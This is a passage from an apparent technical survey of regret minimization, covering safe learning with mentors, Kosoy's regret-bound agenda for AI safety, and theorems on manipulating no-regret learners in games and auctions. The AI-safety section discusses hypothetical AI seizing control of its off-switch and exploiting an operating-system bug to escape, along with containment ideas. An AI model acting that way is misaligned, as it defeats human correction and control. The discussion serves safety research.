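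Maximizing reward is also hard in larger problems. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that when an environment contains traps, even approximating the policy with the highest expected reward is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. This is true even if the agent is choosing between a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

### Learning to avoid catastrophe with a mentor

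An agent in the lever problem needs information that it can't safely get by experiment. A designer might supply that information in advance, for instance by listing the forbidden actions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead gives the agent a mentor, like the human driver who can take over from a self-driving car.

In each round the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do there and does it. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far, so the chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

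$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action}).$$

Small risks matter over many rounds because the chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply. An agent with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also require the agent to ask for help in a share of rounds that approaches zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

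Without some link between situations, the mentor's answer about one would be useless in the next. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than with the mentor's own action in $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. The constant $L$ bounds how quickly the mentor's advice gets worse with distance.

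Even so, the first result is that any algorithm that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each one, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't learn which is safe from answers about other sections. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent then asks nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

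The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, where the dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. A finite VC dimension is also enough if situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of two actions.

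The algorithm has two parts. The first proposes an action by running exponential weights over the candidate policies, updating the weights with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. The second finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is further than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from the current one, the agent treats the current one as unfamiliar and asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

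Exponential weights limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the familiarity rule limits the extra risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$. In the 2025 version of the algorithm, if a single number describes each situation and the agent runs for a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes at most about 32 mistakes, which add at most about $0.03L$ of risk in total, and it asks around 32,000 questions.

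### From survival to reward

Designers want agents to do more than avoid catastrophe, which an agent might achieve by doing nothing. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some changes are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. It defines regret by comparing the rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting point. If the mentor pulls the lever that gives reward and the agent pulls the other, the agent's regret keeps growing for as long as they play.

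The authors split this regret by asking what the mentor would have earned in the situations that the agent reached. One part of the regret comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor, and the other from acting worse within them. They show that

$$\text{regret in reward} \;\le\; (T+1)\times(\text{total extra risk of catastrophe}).$$

Roughly, an irreversible mistake can lose at most the reward of all $T$ rounds, so the expected loss is at most $T$ times the chance of making one. If that chance approaches zero, so does regret per round. The algorithm needs no changes. In the lever problem, it has no earlier answers to rely on, so it asks the mentor before the first pull and has no regret if the mentor chooses correctly.

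These guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor causes a disaster 10% of the time, an agent with no regret against that mentor may cause one just as often. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those without one. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and be available whenever the agent asks. The agent trusts every answer, so anyone who can impersonate the mentor can steer it.

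Local generalization is also a substantial assumption. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. The agent must also measure the distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The paper calls this a major open problem. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment.

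The number of questions is another practical obstacle. It grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. With ten numbers and a million rounds, this comes to about 530,000 questions, again leaving out constants. The algorithm isn't ready for practical use, according to the paper.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and does not reveal what reward the policy would have received. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. This reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

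When losses have no limit, a single careless experiment can be ruinous. Suppose the policy's payoff is 1 minus the distance from familiar situations, and very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Any algorithm that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret and an expected reward of minus infinity, so minimizing regret and maximizing reward both require caution here.

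Abstaining doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and every situation is at a distance of 10,000. The policy may yield a reward of 1 in each of them, or it may yield −9,999. An agent that never acts could miss out on a total of 10,000, while one that acts even once could lose 9,999. The agent faces the same problem as with the two levers, and no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret per round.

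If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut do have an algorithm whose regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. It acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when more rounds are planned. As with the mentor algorithm, the guarantee becomes much weaker as more numbers are needed to describe a situation.

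### An agent that can outperform its advisor

An agent that copies its mentor can't be expected to do much better than the mentor, but an agent running Kosoy's 2019 algorithm can. This agent may pass any decision to an advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action in each state. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap; otherwise, the agent lets the advisor decide.

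An advisor who acts at random qualifies in an environment where every action is safe. Always delegating to that advisor would produce poor results, but the agent still learns to act nearly optimally. Under Kosoy's bounds, delegation also becomes rare as the agent's planning horizon grows. When the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of 8, while the bound on the number of delegations roughly doubles. However, the result covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be true.

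### Could a regret bound guarantee safety?

Kosoy ultimately aims to turn results like this into safety guarantees for very capable AI. Byrnes (2021) explains the plan and disputes parts of it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Kosoy's replies. Under this plan, researchers first find a precise criterion that an AI could satisfy only by behaving safely, then prove a regret bound showing that an algorithm scores close to the best possible on that criterion.

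Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown, would follow indirectly from a regret bound. Suppose an agent loses at least 10 points on average, relative to the best policy, whenever it seizes control of its off-switch. If its expected regret is at most 0.1 points, it seizes the switch with a probability of at most 1%, but if the bound is 5 points, that probability could be as high as 50%. So the bound has to be small compared with the loss from the unsafe act, and the criterion has to make that act lose points.

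Kosoy has proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own standards, than leaving the user to handle them alone. In an algorithm designed to satisfy it, the user and the AI share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail. Byrnes gives the example of a user who has at most a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour. The AI predicts what the user might do, draws five courses of action from that prediction, and picks the one it expects the user to be happiest with later. Even if the AI mistakes a trap for a good idea, the chance that any of the five contains one is at most about 5%. An AI that searched freely for the best-looking plan might choose a trap every time. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk. The argument depends on the user accurately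 judging their own risk of failure.

Byrnes can't point to a particular flaw in the indirect argument for corrigibility but finds it suspiciously easy, as though corrigibility had been "magically pulled out of a hat." If a type of AI tends to develop its own goals and scores badly as a result, nobody can prove a good regret bound for it without first showing how to prevent the very failures the bound was supposed to rule out.

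Byrnes also expects these failures to arise while the AI is learning. To come up with ideas no human has had, an AI would probably need to set itself subgoals, plan its own investigations and learn which lines of thought are productive. Such a system might realize that controlling its off-switch would help it understand its subject better. Byrnes thinks updating probabilities over a list of hypotheses avoids this danger, but doubts this method can reach human-level inventiveness.

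Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack within the model's assumptions, so nobody has to list the attacks. Finding such a proof still takes a lot of work, and the assumptions may be unproved. Kosoy agrees that an AI needs to learn how to think, and is trying to include this in the theory. Kosoy also says that the danger of an AI with the wrong goals does appear in the Bayesian picture, as malign hypotheses among those the AI starts with. Kosoy adds that the proposal is about a class of criteria, which many kinds of algorithm might satisfy.

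The cryptography comparison answers the complaint that the argument is too easy, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a useful bound for the systems people build. Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that use deep neural networks, must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior, although nobody yet knows how to describe that prior for deep networks. Until someone does, a designer can't tell which situations the guarantee covers.

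The proposed guarantees also cover only the AI's intended outputs. An AI might exploit a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

In the 2023 restatement, Kosoy says that a proof would reduce the alignment problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. A provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password, and designers would similarly have to check that their AI meets the assumptions in practice. Kosoy also explains that maximizing average reward over many possible worlds isn't enough, because people live in only one world and an algorithm that does well on average could do badly in it. A regret bound that holds in each world separately would rule this out, but the two levers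 show that no such bound can cover every world.

Another obstacle is that the true world is unlikely to be among the AI's hypotheses, partly because the world contains the computer running the AI. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, so it can make predictions about some things and leave others open. For example, it might require every odd-numbered digit in a sequence to be zero and place no constraint on the even-numbered ones. Kosoy has since analysed regret for such hypotheses in a master's thesis on linear bandits, where the average payoff of an action depends linearly on its features. Kosoy and Appel's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* takes a similar approach to a broader range of decisions.

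## Theorems on whether a regret minimizer can be manipulated

People often study the agents they deal with, and someone who knows roughly how an agent learns can choose its experiences to their own advantage. A seller may set prices for an automated bidder, a platform may write the rules for the agents that trade on it, and a user may misreport their wishes to their own agent. A no-regret learner's guarantee still holds against such an opponent, but it doesn't limit how much the opponent gains.

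### The leader's benchmark

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a repeated game between a learner, who runs a fixed algorithm, and a leader, who knows the game and plans ahead. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is the most a leader can earn per round by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, to which the learner best-responds:

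$$V = \max_{\alpha}\; \max_{b \,\in\, \mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_{\text{leader}}(\alpha, b).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the leader's strategy and $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to it. If there are several, the definition assumes the learner plays the one that is best for the leader.

A leader can earn almost $V$ per round from any no-regret learner if the learner has no weakly dominated actions. The leader plays its committed strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other response lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can choose other responses only in a vanishing share of rounds. Hartline therefore calls an algorithm "manipulable" only if, in some game, a leader who varies its play can keep earning more than $V$ against it.

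Whether a no-regret learner is manipulable depends on its algorithm. The best-known manipulable ones are mean-based, meaning that they rarely play an action whose past payoffs are clearly below the best. Formally, a learner is mean-based if there is a number $\gamma$, shrinking to zero as the number of rounds $n$ grows, such that

$$\sum_{s \le t} u_s(a) \;<\; \max_b \sum_{s \le t} u_s(b) - \gamma n \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[a_t = a] \le \gamma.$$

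With 10,000 rounds and $\gamma = 0.01$, an action that trails the best by more than 100 is chosen with probability at most 1%. Exponential weights and common versions of its bandit form are mean-based. Follow-the-leader is too, although its external regret can be high.

### A manipulation worked through

Deng and colleagues use the following game to prove that mean-based learners can be manipulated. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

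| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Down prefers Mid, which makes the leader lose 2.

If the leader commits to playing Up with probability $p$, the learner's expected payoff is $(1+\epsilon)p - 1$ from Left, $1 - 2p$ from Mid and 0 from Right.

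| Probability of Up | Learner's best response | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/2$ | Mid | −2 |
| From $1/2$ to $1/(1+\epsilon)$ | Right | $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0 |
| Above $1/(1+\epsilon)$ | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, and the leader can earn it by playing Up for ever.

Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and let the game last 10,000 rounds. The leader plays Up for the first 5,000 rounds and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner starts with Left and then plays whichever action would have earned the most so far.

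| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,050 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −4,950, 0 |
| 5,051–10,000 | Down | Right | 9,900 | 0 | −4,950, 0, 0 |

After the leader switches to Down, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is the best reply to Down, but making up its earlier losses takes another 4,950 rounds of Down, and the game ends at that point. The leader averages 0.99 per round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

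The learner earned nothing overall. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned nothing, and always playing Left would have lost 4,950, so the learner's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 4,950, nearly half the number of rounds, because playing Mid would have earned 1 in every round where it played Right.

Exponential weights shifts gradually between actions, so the leader needs longer to profit fully. With the learning rate from Hartline's bound, the leader averages about 0.44 over the same 10,000 rounds. The learner's total external regret is then about 78, and its swap regret is about 2,500. In longer games the leader's average approaches 0.99. Deng and colleagues let $\epsilon$ shrink as the game gets longer, which brings the average to 1. They also show that the same plan works against every mean-based learner. The leader must know the learner's payoffs,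 but not which mean-based algorithm it runs.

This simple plan is also close to the best possible. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give a linear program for the most that a leader can earn against any learner with vanishing external regret. In this game, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, that maximum is about 1.005 per round. In general, though, a leader may not be able to earn the maximum against mean-based learners, because the proof that it is attainable relies on a specially constructed no-regret algorithm. For mean-based learners, Deng and colleagues treat the leader's task as steering a point whose coordinates are the running totals in the last column of the table. They leave open whether the best route can be computed in general.

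Whether a reward maximizer would have done better depends on its beliefs about the leader. If it assumes that the leader draws every move from the same unknown distribution, it will play roughly what has done best so far, and the same plan will work against it. If it knows the plan, it plays Left and then Mid, earning 5,050 while the leader loses 10,000. A leader who foresaw this would not try the plan. In this game, minimizing external regret doesn't protect the agent, and maximizing reward protects it only if it has a good model of its opponent.

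### How low swap regret caps the leader's earnings

Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can average more than the Stackelberg value $V$ in the long run against a learner whose swap regret per round vanishes. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the leader played some mixture of Up and Down. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must be a best response to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing it. The leader could therefore have earned its average from those rounds by committing to the mixture, so that average can't exceed $V$. The same holds for the learner's other actions, and therefore for the whole game.

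In the manipulation above, the leader played only Down in the rounds when the learner played Right. Right is not a best response to Down, so a learner with low swap regret could not have kept playing Right.

Hartline extends the argument to learners that still have some regret. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $b$, $\rho_b$ its average regret in those rounds, and $r$ its total swap regret per round. Then

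$$\text{leader's average} \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + C\,r,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.

Blum and Mansour showed that an agent can achieve low swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Right learns what to play instead of Right, and it weights each round's payoffs by the probability that the agent played Right. The agent then chooses its probabilities so that picking an action and following that action's copy gives those same probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and the copy for Left recommends Left 80% of the time while the copy for Right recommends Left 60% of the time. The agent plays Left with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

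In the worked game, such a learner would start a fresh record when it moved to Right. Mid's losses came while the learner was playing Left, so they count against Mid only in the record for Left. In the record for Right, Mid immediately looks better than Right, so the manipulation fails.

Low external regret is enough in two kinds of game. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, the leader gains only what the learner loses, and the learner's regret guarantee limits that loss. If the learner has only two actions, it can replace the first with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. Each of the first two replacements amounts to playing one action throughout, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of their gains. Low external regret therefore implies low swap regret when there are two actions, which is why the example needs three.

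### When the cap takes a long time to bind

The constant $C$ can be very large. Hartline gives this game, in which the Stackelberg value is again 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, $\epsilon$ |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader wants the learner to play Left against Up, but the learner does slightly better with Right if there is any chance of Up. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If the leader plays Up half the time and the learner always plays Left, the learner's swap regret is only 0.0005 per round, and the leader earns 0.5 per round. In this example, $C$ is 1,000.

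The learner needs a swap regret of at most 0.0001 to hold this leader to 0.1 per round. The best bound Hartline quotes for swap regret is $2h\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$ per round, where $h$ is the range of payoffs and $k$ the number of actions. If the learner has to allow for payoffs as large as 1, the bound falls to 0.0001 only after about 550 million rounds. If it knows its payoffs never exceed 0.001, it can set $h = 0.001$, and about 555 rounds are enough. The bound therefore falls slowly when a choice matters little to the agent but a great deal to someone else, and the agent's algorithm also has to allow for much larger payoffs.

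Keeping swap regret low can also reduce an agent's reward. Brown and colleagues show that when two players both run no-swap-regret algorithms, in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would earn substantially more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. An agent that knows its opponent minimizes swap regret may therefore do better by committing to a strategy than by minimizing its own regret.

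A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs must first discover its Stackelberg strategy through play. Brown and colleagues construct a game in which this takes a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but an exponential number against a mean-based one. Mean-based learners, which are slow and backward-looking, are harder to probe but easier to manipulate once the leader understands them. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the learner reduces the number of rounds to a polynomial for many games and some classes of learner. If the learner is a software agent, a leader that can run a copy of it has such a simulator.

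### Selling to a buyer who learns

The study of manipulable learners began with *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), in which Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who auctions one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies randomly. Suppose the buyer values the item at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 otherwise. A fixed price of 0.5 always sells and earns 0.5 per round, while a price of 1 earns only 0.4. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.5, and the buyer keeps an average surplus of 0.2 per round.

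The item is worth 0.7 to the buyer on average, and a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take almost all of that value. For any $\delta > 0$, the paper gives a strategy that earns the seller an average of at least $(1-\delta)$ times the buyer's average value per round, minus an amount that vanishes as the number of rounds grows.

The seller's basic trick is to give the item away and then overcharge for it. A simpler example is a buyer for whom the item is always worth 0.5. The seller gives it away for 5,000 rounds to anyone who bids high, then charges high bidders 1 for another 5,000. The buyer's cumulative gain from bidding high rises to 2,500 in the first half and falls by 0.5 per round in the second, reaching zero only at the end. Until then, a mean-based buyer keeps paying 1 for something worth 0.5, and the seller collects 5,000, the item's full value over the whole period.

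With a single known value, the seller could have earned the same by charging 0.5 throughout. The trick earns more than a fixed price when values vary, because no fixed price can then collect the full value. In the proof, the seller makes such offers on several bids at staggered times, so that the buyer moves from one bid with a good record to another.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. Both results rely on buyers who are willing to bid more than the item is worth to them. Cai and colleagues treat buyers who never overbid as a separate problem, and the earlier paper gave a simple linear program for the case of one such buyer. Buyers can also choose a better algorithm. Deng and colleagues report that Braverman's team found no-regret strategies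 that limit the seller to what it could earn in a single optimal auction.

### Does the learner lose anything?

In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) argue that a learner can be open to exploitation without suffering regret. They analyze Deng and colleagues' game, assuming the learner gets the worst possible payoff whenever the mean-based condition leaves its choice open. Its total payoff over $n$ rounds is still at least about $-(1.5\sqrt{\gamma} + 2\gamma)\,n$. If $\gamma$ is 0.0001, the loss is at most about 0.015 per round, and it vanishes as $\gamma$ shrinks. The best fixed action earns zero, so the learner's external regret per round vanishes too. They conclude that such algorithms are "predictable" rather than necessarily exploitable, and that predictability may even benefit the learner.

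Their argument holds in the worked game, and not only because of external regret. The learner could never have collected the 4,950 of swap regret by being harder to manipulate, because the leader played Down only in the expectation that the learner would reply with Right. Against a learner with low swap regret, the leader could do no better than a fixed strategy worth 0. If it always played Up, the learner would earn 0.01 per round by playing Left, or 100 in total. If it mixed Up and Down evenly, the learner would earn nothing. The learner therefore loses at most about 100 by being manipulable, while the leader gains 9,900.

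In the example, by contrast, the buyer would have kept 0.2 per round against a seller with the best fixed price, and manipulation takes nearly all of it. Yet Durmann and Kleber note that, according to Braverman's team, the mean-based buyer has no external regret either. A learner with low external regret can therefore lose almost nothing to a manipulator, or nearly everything it would otherwise have gained.

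Low swap regret also has a more general advantage. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes no-swap-regret algorithms as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does better in the long run against every possible leader. Some classic no-regret algorithms lack this property, including the follow-the-regularized-leader family, which contains exponential weights.

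A designer may care about manipulation even when the agent loses nothing. In the worked game, the leader chose the learner's actions for nearly half the rounds and took all the profit. If the learner's actions had also harmed a third party, neither player's payoffs would have included that harm.

### Games with private information or several stages

The swap-regret cap applies to games in which each player picks an action from a list. In a Bayesian game, players also have private information, such as what an item is worth to them. In games like poker or bargaining, they make several decisions in sequence. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explain that swap regret has no single natural definition in either kind of game.

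Consider a buyer whose value may be high or low and who bids aggressively half the time in either case. This buyer might be mixing two plans, "always bid aggressively" and "never bid aggressively", or two others, "bid aggressively only when the value is high" and "bid aggressively only when it is low". Both mixtures produce the same behaviour, but a rule that replaces one plan with another can give different results for each mixture. Theorists have proposed several definitions of regret to deal with this. Researchers had efficient algorithms for minimizing the weaker ones, but it was unclear what protection those definitions gave. The stronger ones do prevent manipulation, but theorists conjecture that some are intractable to minimize.

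Arunachaleswaran and colleagues propose profile swap regret. They split the two players' average joint behaviour into pieces, in each of which both players use a fixed strategy. They then average, across the pieces, how much the learner would gain by switching to a best response. Profile swap regret is the smallest such average over all possible splits. If it is zero, the whole game looks like a mixture of rounds in which the leader committed to a strategy and the learner best-responded, so each round gives the leader at most the Stackelberg value.

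They prove that a learner is non-manipulable in these games if and only if its profile swap regret per round vanishes. They also give an efficient algorithm whose total profile swap regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. However, computing the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. A designer can therefore build an agent with this guarantee, but there is no known efficient way, in general, to check from the record alone whether an unknown agent met it.

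The algorithm also has to observe the leader's actions. If it observes only the reward each of its own options would have earned, it needs low polytope swap regret, a stronger condition, to be safe from manipulation.

### Several learners at once

A platform owner may face many learning agents at once. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a group of learners non-manipulable if a leader can't gain in the long run by varying its play instead of sticking to one fixed strategy. They show that a leader can manipulate a group even if every learner in it has vanishing swap regret.

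Their example has a leader and two learners, who each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner earns 1 by matching the leader, and the leader earns 1 when the learners disagree with each other. Both learners run the same swap-regret algorithm, built from copies of exponential weights as described above. They see the same moves from the leader, so they always have the same probability $p$ of playing 1, but they draw their moves independently. They disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/2$ when $p = 1/2$.

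If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets more than one round ahead. The learners stay almost undecided, and the leader earns almost 1/2 per round. If the leader tosses a fair coin instead, one number will get ahead by luck, and the learners will drift towards it together and agree more often. Collina and colleagues prove that every fixed strategy earns less than alternating by an amount that doesn't vanish.

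The guaranteed difference is only about 0.000006 per round, though for a fair coin the actual difference is about 0.015. The example refutes the idea that individual guarantees together imply a joint one, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

The earlier proof fails here because it sorts rounds by a single learner's action, while with two learners the leader's payoff depends on the pair of actions. Low swap regret makes each learner's action a good response on average over everything the other learner did in the rounds where that action was played, but it does not make each pair of actions a pair of best responses. If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as one player and the earlier result would apply. Competing sellers may not trust each other enough for that, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

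The remedy in the paper aims for a particular set of outcomes. In each of them the leader plays a fixed strategy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response, and the set also contains every mixture of such outcomes. The learners keep a running total of the gap between what has happened and a sequence of outcomes from this set. In each round they do the following:

1. They imagine a game in which their own payoffs are the real ones, but the leader is paid for widening the gap.
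2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, and each learner plays its own part.
3. They see what the leader actually did and update the gap.

In the equilibrium, the imagined leader widens the gap as much as it can, and its move is part of the target outcome for that round. The real leader therefore can't push play further in the direction of the gap. After $T$ rounds, average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target set, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. With a further modification, a leader can reach any outcome in the set with a fixed strategy, so it gains nothing by varying its play. Each learner also has vanishing swap regret.

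This makes the leader's best strategy simple, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the leader's payoff. In the example, a fair coin leaves both learners indifferent, so it is an equilibrium response for one to always play 0 and the other to always play 1. The theorem therefore implies that some fixed strategy earns the leader nearly 1 per round, twice what it got by alternating against the original learners. Collina and colleagues say they value non-manipulability for its simplicity, since the learners no longer have to anticipate a better-informed opponent's changing tactics.

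The remedy also requires the learners to know one another's payoffs and follow the same procedure. If one defects, the others could lose their individual guarantees. The paper therefore has each learner compare its actual payoffs with those it would expect if everyone complied. If the difference grows too large, it switches permanently to an ordinary swap-regret algorithm, which keeps the learner's own swap regret low but does not preserve the joint protection.

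The main difficulty is computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is intractable in general. Collina and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty in all games. They take an arbitrary two-player game and add a leader who sees the learners' probabilities before moving. The leader can bet on any change of action by either learner, and wins exactly what that learner would have gained by making the change. The leader can therefore profit whenever the learners are not at a Nash equilibrium. Learners who held the leader's average profit close to zero would have to be near an equilibrium in most rounds, so they could be used to find approximate equilibria of any two-player game. If they ran efficiently, they would solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. The result holds even if the learners only need low external regret. It doesn't rule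 out efficient methods for games with special structure, and researchers have found some for repeated auctions of a single item.

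## Theorems on how regret minimizers treat other players and their own users

The manipulation theorems assume a leader who plans ahead and learners who don't. In many markets, though, every participant is a learning agent and nobody leads. Theorists can then describe the average pattern of play, but outcomes that fit this description can be bad for some or all of the players.

### Why play approaches an equilibrium

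Play in which neither player has external regret forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, and play in which neither has swap regret forms a correlated equilibrium. The same holds approximately when regret is small. Let $\varphi$ be the frequency with which each pair of actions occurred, and $u$ the first player's payoff. If the first player's external regret is at most $r$ per round, then for every fixed action $a'$

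$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\varphi}\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\varphi}\,u(a',b) \;-\; r.$$

This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, except that a player might still gain up to $r$ by committing to $a'$. This bound goes to zero as both players' regret per round does. Low swap regret gives the same inequality with $f(a)$ in place of $a'$, for every rule $f$ that replaces each action with some other. That inequality is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Brown and colleagues state the result for any set of replacements, and the two players can have different sets.

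The argument doesn't depend on how the players learn or on whether they know each other's payoffs. But it shows only that play approaches the set of equilibria, which can be large. Brown and colleagues prove that for any coarse correlated equilibrium of a game, good or bad, some pair of no-regret algorithms reaches it. The two algorithms follow a prearranged schedule of moves, and each checks that the other is complying. An algorithm that sees too many violations switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, so it keeps its guarantee against any opponent. A designer who knows only that two agents have low regret therefore can't tell which equilibrium they will reach.

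### What these equilibria leave open

Regret minimizers can end up with low joint payoffs. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Two players who always hunt hare have no external regret and no swap regret, because a hunter who switched alone would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Both would earn twice as much if they switched together.

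The split can also be very unequal. If two firms earn 10 and 1 when both adopt the first firm's technical standard, 1 and 10 when both adopt the second's, and nothing when they differ, they can use the first firm's standard forever without regret. The second firm would earn nothing instead of 1 if it switched alone.

Outsiders, such as the seller in an auction, may lose too. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example of a repeated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Two bidders both value the item at 1. In each round they make the same bid as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency, and each wins half the time. Each earns about 0.271 per round. Neither has external regret, because no fixed bid would earn more than 0.27. The seller gets about 0.46 per item, although two bidders competing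 in a single auction would push the price to about 1.

Nor does play have to settle down. In the rock-paper-scissors game where each player gets −6 for a tie, the two players who took turns best-responding went through these six rounds repeatedly:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | rock | rock | scissors | scissors | paper | paper |
| Second player | scissors | paper | paper | rock | rock | scissors |
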